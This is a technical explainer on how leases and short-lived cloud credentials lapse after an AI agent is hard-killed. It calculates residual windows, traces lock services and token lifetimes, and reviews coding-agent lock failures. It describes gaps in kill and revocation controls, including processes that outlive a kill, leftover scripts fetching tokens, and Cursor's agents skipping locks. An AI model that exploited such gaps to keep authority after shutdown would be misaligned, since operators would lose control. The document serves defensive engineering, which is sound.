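# Expiring Leases and Short-Lived Credentials That Lapse When an AI Agent Dies

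## What a killed agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on computers. As it works, it acquires rights in other systems, such as a lock that keeps other programs off a file, a token that a cloud provider accepts, or a rented machine. If someone stops the agent abruptly, those rights stay in force because they are recorded on other computers, which the kill doesn't affect. Expiring leases and short-lived credentials are the standard solution. The service that grants a right gives it an end time, which the agent keeps extending while it runs. When the agent dies, the extensions stop and the right expires at its last end time.

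How long "a while" lasts, and what can happen in the meantime, varies a great deal from one kind of right to another.

### How an agent comes to hold things

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness, the program around the model in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final answer.

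The harness and its tools access files and servers, and they need a credential for anything protected. A credential is data, such as a token or an API key, that proves to a service that its holder may do something.

Most tool calls, such as listing a folder, leave nothing behind, but some leave a lot. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that one successful call can return a new API key, start a hosted service or a machine, open an account, or create another agent somewhere else. In its cloud machine example, the same permitted "create" call can produce a machine that may only read the data for one task, or a machine attached to a much broader service identity, and the transaction record can look identical in both cases. Anyone who tries to work out what a dead agent held from only a log of its calls may get the wrong answer.

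An agent may also be split into several parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally ran everything in one container, an isolated software environment that behaves like a small machine. When a container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then separated the event log, the harness, and the sandbox where the model's code runs, and put access tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. After a crash, a new harness can now read the log and continue. This makes the service more reliable, but it leaves no single component to kill. A harness crash does not, by itself, stop the sandbox or invalidate a token in the vault.

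A hard kill stops a process immediately, without running its cleanup code. On Linux, the usual method is the SIGKILL signal, which a process cannot catch, block or ignore, according to the Debian manual. A program can catch a different signal, SIGTERM, and clean up before it exits. Cutting the power or deleting the virtual machine has the same effect as SIGKILL. The operating system reclaims the resources it tracks, such as memory and open files, but it doesn't track remote locks, keys or rented machines, so those remain.

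Even a local process can keep running after the agent reports that its task has stopped. In experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), described in *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen when a task's identifier refers to a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself.

### Cleanup, revocation and expiry

An agent's authority can end in three ways. The agent can give it up, someone else can withdraw it, or it can expire. These ways differ mostly in what has to be working when the authority needs to end.

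Cleanup means the agent releases its own locks, returns its credentials and deletes its machines. This is the quickest and tidiest method, and an agent that exits normally has no reason to skip it. But it requires the agent's code to be running and correct, the network to be up, and the agent's list of what it holds to be complete. A hard kill stops the code, so cleanup can't run even if the other conditions are met.

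Revocation means that an operator, or a program acting for one, withdraws a right before it expires. It can take effect in seconds and needs no cooperation from the agent, but someone has to notice that the agent has died and find out what rights it held. It also needs a working path to the issuer, which granted the right, and from there to every verifier, which checks at each request whether the right is still valid. Large systems have many verifiers, and these often cache earlier decisions to save time.

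Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when the last stretch of that path breaks. They set up eight gateways, the checkpoints through which an agent's tool calls pass, and two receivers that each forwarded revocations to four of them. Then they blocked only one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver accepted the revocation, stored it and returned a success code, so the sender had every sign of success while the receiver's four gateways went on admitting calls. In each of 30 runs, 112 of 225 calls (49.78%) took effect after the revocation. That percentage reflects the test's design, which assigned 112 calls to those gateways in advance, and is not an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice. With a live agent choosing its own next steps, the same fault let through 344 calls, of which 145 changed files or databases.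 When the revocation did reach the gateways, they denied all 31 later calls.

Liu and colleagues also state that no protocol that must tolerate arbitrary network delays can deliver new information to a gateway that nobody can reach.

Expiry gets around that limit by sending the bad news in advance. The right carries its end time from the day it is granted, and the verifier compares that time with a clock. Nobody has to notice that the agent has died, and no message has to arrive. The requirements are that the verifier has a reasonable clock and that it actually makes the comparison. (In the formal model that Liu and colleagues use, each delegated right does have an expiry time, and a cut-off gateway that enforced it would stop admitting calls then.)

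Expiry has no effect until the end time, however urgent the matter is. It can also remove the rights of a healthy agent that loses its connection to the issuer. And it does not stop a misbehaving agent that is still renewing, unless the issuer refuses the next renewal. It makes sense, therefore, to combine cleanup for orderly exits, revocation for speed, and expiry for cases where both have failed.

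Expiring leases and short-lived credentials do not undo what an agent has already done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that withdrawing a credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider before it is shut down. The shutdown appears successful locally, since the cancellation succeeds, the operator revokes the token, and the process exits. A remote worker still picks up the message and completes the reservation. Zhu and Wang regard short-lived credentials and leases as effective only where the issuer's rules govern every use of the right, any further credentials made from it, and any work already accepted.

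### Where leases come from

This use of the word "lease" comes from file storage. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) described workstations that read files from a shared server and kept local copies for speed. A local copy is only safe to use while nobody changes the original. They defined a lease as a contract giving its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". In their system, while a workstation held a lease on a file, the server would not let anyone change the file without that workstation's approval.

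In their example, a workstation runs a typesetting program and gets a 10-second lease on the program's file. If it runs the program again 5 seconds later, it can use its local copy without contacting the server. After 10 seconds, it has to check with the server first. When an administrator installs a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If one of them has crashed, the server waits for that lease to expire and then goes ahead, without needing to find out what happened to the workstation. If the clocks keep time correctly, a crash delays other users by a few seconds and never leaves anyone working from an out-of-date copy.

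Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the later Andrew file system, which in effect gave out leases that never expired and relied on notifying workstations of changes. That is a form of revocation, so it failed when the server could not reach a workstation. The server let the change proceed anyway, and the workstation could keep using stale data until its next check, up to ten minutes later.

Time limits were already in use before 1989. The internet's naming system set how long computers should keep an address, though the address could change in the meantime. A Xerox file system had locks with timeouts, but these set the minimum time before another user could break the lock, which is nearly the reverse of a lease. Gray and Cheriton added a limit that both sides act on and a way to extend it.

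Time-limited credentials developed alongside leases. *Kerberos* (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988) describes the login system that MIT built for its campus network. A user typed a password once and received a ticket, an encrypted record that included a timestamp and a lifetime. This main ticket lasted 8 hours, and the user's software could use it to get tickets for particular services, none of which could outlast it. To check a ticket, a service decrypted it and confirmed that it had not expired, without contacting the issuer.

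Kerberos also used cleanup. Logging out destroyed the user's tickets automatically, and if someone left a public workstation without logging out, the tickets expired at the end of their lifetime. Steiner and colleagues listed the choice of lifetime as an open problem. A long lifetime gives a thief more time to use a stolen ticket, while a short one makes users type their passwords more often. Repeated requests don't inconvenience software, which is one reason an agent's tokens can last much less than 8 hours.

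In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) made the lease a general rule rather than just a useful technique. They argued that since crashes will happen anyway, programs may as well have no other way to stop. A separate shutdown procedure is extra code, and it isn't always faster. In what they called a casual comparison, a Red Hat Linux machine was back up 75 seconds after a crash and 104 seconds after a clean reboot. The off switch in their design is outside the component and runs none of its code. One of their examples is the command that sends SIGKILL, a hard kill.

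A component that may stop at any moment can't be relied on to release its resources, so Candea and Fox require all resources to be "leased, rather than permanently allocated". They apply this to stored data as well as computation. A free e-mail account gets a six-month lease that each login renews, and the provider may purge the data when the lease expires. A computation gets a lease on the processor, and a watchdog terminates it if it fails to renew. Candea and Fox rule out infinite leases and want one policy for the whole application to set the longest permitted term.

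That last part is harder to apply to agents. Candea and Fox limited their proposal to systems inside one data centre under one administration, where somebody has the authority to set such a policy. An agent may hold a lock from one service, a token from a cloud provider and a key from a third company, and each issuer sets its own term. The agent's owner can sometimes ask for a shorter one. Where an issuer offers only keys that never expire, the crash-only rule fails, and somebody has to find and revoke those keys by hand.

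### The residual window

The residual window is the time between an agent's death and the moment its authority stops being accepted. It is easy to calculate for a lease that is renewed at regular intervals.

Call the length of the grant the term, *T*, and suppose that the agent renews every *h* seconds, with *h* smaller than *T*. Each renewal restarts the full term. If the agent dies *s* seconds after its last renewal, then *T* − *s* seconds remain. Since *s* lies somewhere between 0 and *h*, the window lies between *T* − *h* and *T*. If death is equally likely at any point in the cycle, *s* averages *h*/2, and so:

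average residual window = *T* − *h*/2

With a 60-second term and a renewal every 20 seconds, an agent keeps its right for 40 to 60 seconds after it dies, or 50 on average.

If a renewal failed shortly before the death, *s* can be larger than *h*, which shortens the window, so the upper limit of *T* still holds. Frequent renewal makes the average window slightly longer. Renewing every 5 seconds instead of every 20 raises it from 50 seconds to 57.5, because the agent is more likely to die with nearly a full term left. Only a shorter term lowers the worst case, but it requires more frequent renewal, which adds overhead (Gray and Cheriton calculated how much for their file server).

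If the agent replaces a credential only when it expires, *h* equals *T*. The window then ranges from zero to the full term and averages half the term.

The formula leaves out disagreement between clocks, and it assumes that renewals stop when the agent does.

### An agent killed at 14:00

Suppose an operator hard-kills a coding agent at 14:00:00. The agent holds a 60-second lease on a lock, last renewed at 13:59:50. It also holds a one-hour cloud token issued at 13:40 and an API key that expires at midnight. At 13:00 it started a sandbox with a four-hour limit. The kill stops the harness but not the sandbox, which runs on a separate, rented machine.

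| What the agent holds | Start of current term | Lapses at | Residual window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock lease, 60 seconds | 13:59:50 | 14:00:50 | 50 seconds |
| Cloud token, 1 hour | 13:40:00 | 14:40:00 | 40 minutes |
| Sandbox, 4 hours | 13:00:00 | 17:00:00 | 3 hours |
| API key, fixed end date | some earlier day | midnight | 10 hours |

After the agent dies, its lock makes other programs wait until 14:00:50, which is a minor nuisance. The token and the key still work until they expire for anyone or anything with a copy, and a script still running in the sandbox may well have one. The sandbox costs money until 17:00, and whatever the agent started in it can keep running until then.

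A dead agent's authority ends completely only when the last of its leases and credentials expires. Cutting the lock's term from 60 seconds to 10 would free the file sooner, but the API key would still work until midnight. An operator who wants that authority to end sooner should shorten the key's lifetime first.

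## How a lock lease lapses

The lock in that example came free 50 seconds after the kill. That figure depends on two assumptions: that renewals stop at the moment of death, and that another program can take the lock as soon as the lease ends. Neither quite holds in a working lock service, and Chubby shows why. Google built Chubby so that programs spread over thousands of machines could agree on which of them was in charge of a job. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes it in enough detail to follow a lock from grant to lapse.

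### One lease per client

A Chubby installation, called a cell, normally has five servers with copies of the same small database. The servers elect one of themselves master, and the programs that use the cell (its clients) send all their requests to it. A client sees the database as a collection of small files, and any file can serve as a lock. The locks are advisory, meaning that a lock on a file stops other clients from locking it but not from changing it. Google's programs often keep a lock for hours or days, for instance while one server acts as the head of a storage system.

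A Chubby client opens a session when it first contacts the master, and the session has a single lease instead of one for each lock. The client's locks, open files and cached copies normally stay valid as long as the session does. A client with forty locks therefore renews one lease, and if it dies, it loses all forty together. The master guarantees not to end the session on its own initiative before the lease ends. It may extend the lease but never shorten it.

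The client renews its lease by sending a KeepAlive call. The master holds the call until the current lease has nearly run out, then replies with a new end time, which extends the lease by 12 seconds by default. The client immediately sends another KeepAlive, so the master almost always has one waiting.

Before changing a file, the master also uses these replies to tell every client with a cached copy to discard it. It makes the change only after each client has confirmed or that client's lease has lapsed. A dead client can't confirm, so it can delay changes to a file it was only reading and had no lock on. Burrows reports delays of up to tens of seconds from this cause. Gray and Cheriton accepted the same wait in their file server.

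### The grace period

The client keeps its own timer, which allows for the time the master's reply spent on the network and for clocks that run at different speeds. The client therefore treats the lease as over a little early.

If that timer runs out before a reply arrives, the client can't determine whether its session still exists. It empties its cache, blocks the application's calls to Chubby and warns the application that the session is in "jeopardy". Then it waits for a grace period, 45 seconds by default. If a KeepAlive gets through in that time, work resumes and the only effect on the application is a delay. Otherwise the client reports that the session has expired. An agent's harness could respond to the jeopardy warning by pausing any tool call that depends on the lock.

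The 45-second grace period is meant to keep a live client from giving up too soon while it can't reach the cell. It runs inside the client, so a hard kill stops it, and it doesn't add to the time a dead client keeps its lock.

### From the kill to the next holder

A lock that a client releases normally is available to other clients immediately. But if the lock comes free because its holder died or lost its network connection, the master blocks new claims on it for a period called the lock-delay. Clients choose the length of this delay in advance, up to one minute.

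The delay exists because the dead client may have sent a request to another service just before it died, and that request may still be in transit. If a new holder started work immediately, the old request could arrive in the middle of that work. Chubby also offers fencing numbers, which it packs into what it calls sequencers, but the receiving service has to check them. The one-minute maximum stops a faulty client from making a lock unavailable for an arbitrarily long time.

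Suppose a client with the default lease and the longest lock-delay gets a hard kill at 14:00:00. In round figures, this happens:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:59:55 | The master answers a KeepAlive. The lease now ends at 14:00:07, and the client sends its next KeepAlive. |
| 14:00:00 | The hard kill stops the client. |
| 14:00:07 | The master answers the KeepAlive that was already waiting. The lease now ends at 14:00:19. |
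| 14:00:19 | No further KeepAlive has come. The session ends and the lock-delay begins. |
| 14:01:19 | Another client can take the lock. |

At 14:00:07 the master renews the lease of a client that has been dead for seven seconds. This happens because the client sends each KeepAlive about 12 seconds before the master acts on it, so this one was sent before the client died. If the master detects that the caller has gone and drops the waiting call, the session ends at 14:00:07 and the lock is available at 14:01:07. If it doesn't, the residual window is between 12 and 24 seconds, so it can exceed one full term.

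Most of the wait in this example comes from the lock-delay, which the client could have set lower. A heavily loaded master may also raise the lease extension from 12 seconds to around 60 to handle fewer KeepAlives. In the worst case, a dead client's session then lasts about two minutes, and the next holder waits about three minutes for the lock.

Chubby's ephemeral files disappear when the session ends, too. The master deletes an ephemeral file once no client has it open, so programs use these files to show that they are running. Other clients can watch for the file to disappear and so detect the program's death after the same residual window.

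### When the master changes

The master's timer determines when a session lapses. If the master fails, that timer stops, and no session can lapse until the cell has elected a new master. Burrows points out that this is safe for lease-holders, because it amounts to extending their leases. However, anyone waiting for a dead client's session to lapse has to wait longer.

The new master can read the sessions and locks from the database, but not how much time each lease had left, so it gives every session the longest lease the old master might have granted. Suppose the client is again killed at 14:00:00 and the master fails at 14:00:05. Burrows reports that the last change of master in one typical cell took 14 seconds, which would put the new master in place at 14:00:19. If the longest possible lease was 12 seconds, the dead client's session then lasts until about 14:00:31. If it was 60 seconds,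 the session lasts until about 14:01:19. The lock-delay begins after the session ends.

A dead client also slows down clients that don't use its locks. The new master waits for every session to acknowledge the change of master or lapse before it lets normal work resume. In a large cell, according to Burrows, at least one session almost certainly fails to acknowledge, so the master has to wait for the longest possible lease. Ephemeral files can last even longer, because the new master gives clients about a minute to reopen them before it deletes any.

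Burrows counted 61 outages in 700 cell-days, or one per cell every eleven or twelve days, and 52 of them lasted less than 30 seconds. Few clients will be killed during an outage by chance, but a single fault, such as a network failure in the data centre, can bring down the client and the master together.

The same rule applies in etcd, an open-source store for small pieces of shared data. Its *Failure modes* document, which covers an older version, explains that a new leader (etcd's word for the master) automatically extends all leases so that server problems don't end any of them early.

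If leaders keep changing, though, a lease's time limit can keep resetting without anyone renewing the lease. In *RFE*, a ticket in Red Hat's issue tracker, King describes how this could cause problems in a cluster that stores its event records in etcd and relies on expiry to delete them. A change of leader would reset the time limits, so old records would pile up. Programs that read the records would then use more memory and processing power, which would destabilise etcd and cause another change of leader. King offers this as a scenario and isn't certain that the limits reset in quite this way. The proposed remedy is an experimental setting that makes etcd save each lease's remaining time, so that a new leader can continue from there.

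### Other lock services and queues

Chubby is internal to Google, so developers elsewhere mostly use open-source or cloud services. These services differ in which computer times the lease and in what disappears when the lease expires.

| System | Who keeps the timer | Usual term | What happens at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chubby session | The master, with a cautious copy in the client | 12 seconds, up to about 60 under load | Locks lapse and ephemeral files go, often after a delay |
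| ZooKeeper session | The cluster | What the client asks for, within limits | The cluster deletes the session's ephemeral nodes |
| etcd lease | The cluster | 60 seconds in the lock library | The cluster deletes every key attached to the lease |
| Kubernetes leader election | Each rival for the lock | 15 seconds | Nothing, until a rival overwrites the record |
| Amazon SQS message | The queue | 30 seconds | The message becomes visible again |

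Apache ZooKeeper is the closest of these to Chubby. According to the *ZooKeeper Programmer's Guide*, a client requests a session timeout and the server grants one between 2 and 20 "ticks" long, a unit that the operator sets. A two-second tick allows timeouts of 4 to 40 seconds. Any request keeps the session alive, and an idle client sends a ping to do the same.

If the cluster receives nothing from a client for the whole timeout, it deletes the session's ephemeral nodes, which are small records like Chubby's ephemeral files, and notifies every connected client that was watching them. The client whose session ended gets no notice unless it reconnects. A dead agent doesn't need the notice, but an agent that has only lost its connection may still believe it holds a lock that now belongs to another client, unless it keeps its own timer and stops in time.

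When a session ends, ZooKeeper deletes only that session's ephemeral nodes. A lock built from an ordinary node has no lease, so it remains after the holder's session ends. ZooKeeper also offers ordinary nodes with a time limit, but an administrator has to enable that feature.

In etcd, the lease is a separate object. A client requests a lease for a set number of seconds, the server decides the actual term, and the client attaches keys (named records) to the lease. When the lease ends, etcd deletes every attached key. A key with no lease stays until someone deletes it, so here too a developer can leave a record in place indefinitely by omitting one field.

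The locking library that comes with etcd gives leases a term of 60 seconds unless the developer chooses another, according to etcd's *concurrency* (2024). A program that closes its session properly revokes the lease. If the program stops without closing the session, the lease lasts until its term ends. In *How to configure the heartbeat duration/deadline/time for leader election performed using client/v3*, a developer stopped a program with a keyboard interrupt, found that the dead program still held the lease, and asked how to shorten the wait. The answer was to set the session's time limit. The program evidently had no cleanup code for an interrupt, so the lease stayed in place as it would have after a hard kill.

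An etcd lock can be freed before its lease expires. Each lease has an ID, and a revoke request with that ID immediately deletes the keys attached to the lease. An operator who has killed an agent and knows its lease ID can therefore free its locks in one step. A restarted agent can also use the ID to resume its old lease, so it doesn't have to wait for locks held by its previous run. Both options work only if the ID was stored outside the process that died.

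Kubernetes, the widely used system for running containers, has a much simpler kind of Lease, a record containing the holder's name, the length of the term and the time of the last renewal. No server acts on it when the term ends. In the standard method for electing a leader, rival programs check the record every two seconds or so, and a rival that has seen no change for 15 seconds writes its own name there. If an agent dies and no other program tries to take over, the agent's name stays in the record. Anyone using the record to see whether an agent is alive therefore has to check the renewal time as well as the name.

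Message queues use expiry to hand out work. When a worker collects a message from Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS), the queue hides that message from other workers for a period called the visibility timeout. The timeout is 30 seconds by default and 12 hours at most. The worker can ask for more time, and it deletes the message when it has finished. If the worker dies before finishing, the message reappears when the timeout ends and another worker collects it.

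When the lease lapses, the job starts again, and the queue has no record of how far the first worker got. Repeating the job is harmless if it only resizes a picture. But if an agent died after placing an order and before filing the receipt, repeating the job could place a second order.

### Locks among coding agents

Agents that share a codebase need a way to avoid taking the same task, and a lock is the obvious candidate. Two companies described how they tried this in early 2026.

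Cursor, which makes a code editor built around AI agents, ran large groups of agents on single projects such as a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the first arrangement, in which agents of equal status shared one coordination file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own status. A lock was supposed to keep two agents from claiming the same task.

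Agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Some failed while holding a lock, some tried to acquire a lock they already had, and some changed the file without taking the lock at all. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Cursor's longer account, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the output at one to three agents and adds that more prompting didn't help because the agents didn't understand what holding the lock meant.

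Only one agent can hold the lock at a time. If waiting for it was the only thing slowing the agents, and twenty of them did the work of two or three, then each must have held the lock for roughly a third to a half of its working time, which is very long for updating a status file.

Lin next tried removing the locks. Agents could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This suits agents that may die at any moment, because a dead agent leaves no lock to release. Lin found this simpler and more robust than locking, although the agents still avoided difficult tasks. In the final design, planner agents issue tasks, and each worker agent completes its task on its own copy of the code without talking to other workers. Two workers sometimes change the same file, and Cursor leaves any conflict for later work to resolve.

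Locks caused much less trouble at Anthropic. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks for just under $20,000. Each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it wrote a text file into a shared folder named current_tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the shared code and removed its file.

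These files are locks that never expire. In the design as described, only the agent that made a file removes it, so an agent that dies leaves its claim in the shared folder. At least one agent killed itself by accident when it ran a command that sent a hard-kill signal meant for other processes. Carlini doesn't report what happened to its claim or mention abandoned claims as a problem.

The likely reason is that each file covered one task among many, so a leftover file would block only that task while the other 15 agents carried on with the rest. At Cursor, every agent had to go through the same coordination file, so a single forgotten lock could stop all of them. How much work a dead agent's lock blocks thus depends on how many other agents need what it covers and how long it lasts.

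Claiming tasks stopped working when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, because that was effectively a single task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini got the agents making progress again by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files and giving the new compiler a random selection of the rest. Different agents then ran into different bugs.

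### What a lease would have changed

A lease would have released the locks held by agents that failed. With a 60-second term, the other agents at Cursor would have waited up to a minute and then continued. In Anthropic's folder, the dead agent's claim would have expired, and another agent could have picked up the task. Several newer tools for coding agents use leases. One of them, dibs, makes each claim on a file a lease, so a crashed agent leaves no stale locks.

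Forgotten locks are harder to handle than locks left by dead agents, because the agent that forgot is still running. In Chubby, a library inside the client renews the lease in the background for as long as the client runs. If an agent's harness did the same, it would keep renewing the lease after the model had forgotten the lock and moved on to other work, so the lease would not lapse while the harness was running.

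If the model had to renew the lease itself, a lock it forgot would come free, but it might also forget to renew during a long test run and lose a lock it still needed. Carlini observes that Claude can't tell time and will spend hours running tests, which makes it a poor choice for renewing a lease every 20 seconds. A fixed limit on the total time an agent may hold a lock, however often it renews, would free forgotten locks, but it would also cut off an agent with a legitimately long job.

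It may be better to have program code handle the lock instead of the model. AgentWeave's *File Locking* shows a short block of code that takes the lock, changes the task's record, saves it and releases the lock. The model can't forget a step because the code performs them all. If the code crashes partway through, the lock times out after five minutes, and the next program that needs the lock removes the stale one. Cursor's agents needed their lock only to update a file, so this would probably have prevented most of the long holds.

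A lease would not have stopped the agents that wrote to the file without taking the lock. Chubby's locks wouldn't have either, since they are advisory. Stopping those writes requires a check at the moment of writing. Cursor's second scheme had such a check and rejected writes based on an out-of-date copy. The dibs tool can do something similar with hooks that block edits to a file another agent has claimed.

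A lease also doesn't help when agents claim too much. *Before the Pull Request* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises an experiment with coding agents in which full coordination cut the number of conflicting edits from 104 to 12. In 12 cases, however, an agent couldn't get any work because others held broad leases. Those agents were still running and their leases were valid. Narrower claims would have freed some of the work, but shorter leases would not, because the holders could have kept renewing them.

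Once a dead agent's claim has lapsed, the next agent still has to find out what was already done. Work that the dead agent saved to the shared code is safe, but anything else may sit in a private copy that nobody looks at. *Resilience and Task Recovery System* describes how Marcus, a system that runs many coding agents in parallel, uses leases to detect dead agents, with a safeguard against mistaking a live agent for a dead one. Marcus then returns the task to the pool and keeps the progress the dead agent had committed, so the next agent doesn't have to start from nothing.

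## How a short-lived cloud token lapses

A dead agent's cloud token is more dangerous than its lock, because any program with a copy of the token can still use it. Chubby's master records every session and determines when each one ends, but many cloud services keep no such record of tokens and rely on the expiry time written in each token.

### From the machine to the verifier

Suppose an agent runs on a rented machine and needs to read files in the same provider's storage service. The operator gives the machine an identity with permission to read those files. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls this identity a role, Google calls it a service account, and Microsoft calls it a managed identity. Programs on the machine can then ask for tokens at a special network address, the metadata service, so the operator doesn't have to put a password on the machine.

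The provider runs the machine, so it knows where the request came from and accepts that as proof of identity. On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the platform then uses a certificate to prove the machine's identity to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. The certificate lasts 90 days and Azure replaces it after 45, according to Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions*. The issuer creates a token that lists whom it represents, what it is for and when it expires, then signs it with a private key.

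Google Cloud's *Token types* shows a decoded token in a common format, the JSON Web Token (JWT). It names the issuer, the account and the scope, which is the set of services or actions the token covers. It also has an issue time and an expiry time, both counted in seconds since the start of 1970. In the example these are 1744850967 and 1744851267, so the token lasts 300 seconds. (A program that has the account's signing key can make this kind of token itself, so a leftover key matters more than any one token's expiry.)

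The agent sends its token with each request. The storage service, as verifier, checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which shows that nobody has altered the expiry time. It then checks that the token's scope covers the request and compares the expiry time with its own clock. Once that time has passed, the service rejects the token even if the signature is valid.

A running agent fetches new credentials before its current ones expire. AWS makes the new set available on a machine at least five minutes before the old one expires, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. A dead agent doesn't fetch the new set, so its last one lapses.

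### Checking alone or asking the issuer

A verifier that works this way needs only the issuer's public key. The drawback, as Insinuator's security blog post *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains, is that the service never calls back to the issuer, so it doesn't detect a revocation recorded there.

The alternative is for the verifier to check the token with the issuer when a request arrives, a step called introspection. A revocation then takes effect at the next check. But each check adds a network call and can't be completed while the issuer is down. A draft internet standard, which expired without adoption, proposed a compromise in which verifiers would periodically download a list of revoked tokens.

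If a person or program reports the agent's death, lookups with the issuer can shorten the time the token remains usable afterward. Otherwise, the issuer keeps confirming that the token is valid until it expires.

With Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, Entra ID notifies services of events such as a disabled account in near real time, so Microsoft lets the tokens last longer. Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* gives 24 to 28 hours for them, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for an ordinary access token. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, a software account's token is revoked when the account is disabled, deleted or rated high risk by Microsoft's security service. The death of a process triggers none of these events, so unless someone disables its account, a longer token lifetime only keeps the token valid for longer.

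Google's user tokens and service-account tokens both last an hour by default, and the program that holds them cannot read either kind. But only user tokens can be revoked early. An operator can therefore cut off a coding agent that is logged in as a developer, but has to wait for the token to expire if the same agent uses a service account.

AWS combines the two approaches. Nobody can revoke its temporary credentials before they expire, but AWS evaluates their permissions at each use, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. An operator can therefore remove all the permissions from credentials that are still valid. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a "Revoke active sessions" button that does this by adding a rule that denies all permissions to sessions that began before a certain time.

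That rule affects every session using the role, so healthy agents that share it with the dead agent have to get new credentials too. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* also describes rules that block a single named session. These are more useful for stopping one dead agent, provided the operator gave each agent's session its own name. Either kind of rule can take a few minutes to reach every service.

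### How long cloud tokens last

The three large providers differ a great deal in how long their tokens last.

| Credential | Usual lifetime | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| AWS credentials from assuming a role | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, depending on the role's setting |
| AWS credentials on a rented machine | About 6 hours | About 6 hours |
| Google service-account token | 1 hour | 12 hours, if the organisation allows it |
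| Azure managed-identity token | About 24 hours | The operator can't configure it |

A program that assumes an AWS role can request credentials that last as little as 15 minutes, according to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*. If it uses one role's credentials to assume another role, the new credentials last at most an hour. Some other kinds of temporary AWS credentials can last up to 36 hours.

The role's maximum duration doesn't apply to credentials that a machine gets from the metadata service. AWS says on its news blog that these last at most six hours, although the sample reply in the same post shows an expiry time 6 hours and 19 minutes after the last update. An agent's credentials may therefore last six hours even if the operator set the role's maximum to one hour.

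Suppose each set of credentials lasts six hours and the agent switches to the next set five minutes before the old one expires. By the formula for the residual window, the agent's credentials would remain valid for roughly five minutes to six hours after it dies, or just over three hours on average. If the agent instead assumed a role for 15 minutes at a time, those credentials would last at most 15 minutes after its death, but the machine's own six-hour credentials would still be available to anything that requested them.

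Google's service-account tokens last an hour by default, but their lifetime can be set anywhere from 5 minutes to 12 hours. A program can request a shorter lifetime than the default, but a longer one requires a change to the organisation's policy.

Azure's managed identities have by far the longest window. According to Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations*, the platform caches their tokens for around 24 hours to improve speed and reliability, and nobody can force an early refresh. If an agent replaces its token only when it expires, the average residual window is about 12 hours. Microsoft relies on continuous access evaluation to revoke its other day-long tokens early, but that feature doesn't support managed identities.

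The cache can also delay an operator's removal of permissions. If a managed identity gets its permissions through a group, its membership is written into the token, so removing the identity from the group may take hours to have any effect. Microsoft recommends granting permissions directly to the identity when changes need to take effect quickly.

### When the machine is gone

Terminating the machine prevents it from requesting more tokens, but doesn't cancel the ones it already has.

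A system-assigned identity belongs to one machine, and Azure deletes it along with that machine. Microsoft says tokens issued before the deletion remain valid until they expire. Some services also look for the identity in Microsoft's directory and refuse the request if they can't find it, but Azure's role-based permission system doesn't check and keeps accepting the token. If the machine used a user-assigned identity instead, the identity remains until somebody deletes it.

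Under the general rules of AWS and Google Cloud, a copy of a machine's credentials stored elsewhere should keep working after the machine is terminated. Google's service-account tokens and AWS role credentials stay valid until they expire, and terminating the machine doesn't change the expiry time. AWS also checks the role's permissions each time a program uses the credentials, but termination doesn't change those either.

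Killing only the agent's process has even less effect. On both AWS and Azure, any program on the machine can request credentials from the metadata service, because the identity belongs to the machine and the service doesn't distinguish the agent from other programs. A script that the agent left running can therefore keep getting new tokens, so renewals don't necessarily stop when the agent dies.

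In the running example, the sandbox runs until 17:00. If it can get one-hour tokens under its own identity, a leftover script could fetch one at 16:59 and send it to another computer. That copy would work until 17:59, almost four hours after the kill. In such a case, access can last at most one full token lifetime after the machine stops.

### Tokens tied to a pod or a job

Some systems tie a token's life to the work it is for, with a time limit as a backup.

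Kubernetes runs programs in pods, groups of one or more containers that share a machine. Each pod normally gets a token that contains the pod's unique ID and an expiry time. When a program presents the token to the Kubernetes control service, the service checks whether the pod still exists. If somebody has deleted the pod, the service soon starts refusing the token, even if it has 50 minutes left. This lookup does help with a dead agent, because once its pod is deleted, nobody has to revoke the token separately.

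A pod can outlive the agent inside it. After a hard kill, Kubernetes usually restarts the container in the same pod, so the old token remains valid. If the whole machine loses power, Kubernetes waits about five minutes by default before it starts removing the machine's pods. Even after a pod is deleted, an outside service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires. This can be serious because Kubernetes can extend these tokens to as much as a year so that older programs that never reload them keep working.

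GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on code stored at GitHub, creates a token for each job. The token covers the job's repository and expires when the job finishes, or after 24 hours at most. If an agent is the job's main program, killing the agent will normally make the job fail, and the token then expires. If the agent was running in the background, the job may continue for hours after the agent is killed, with the token still valid.

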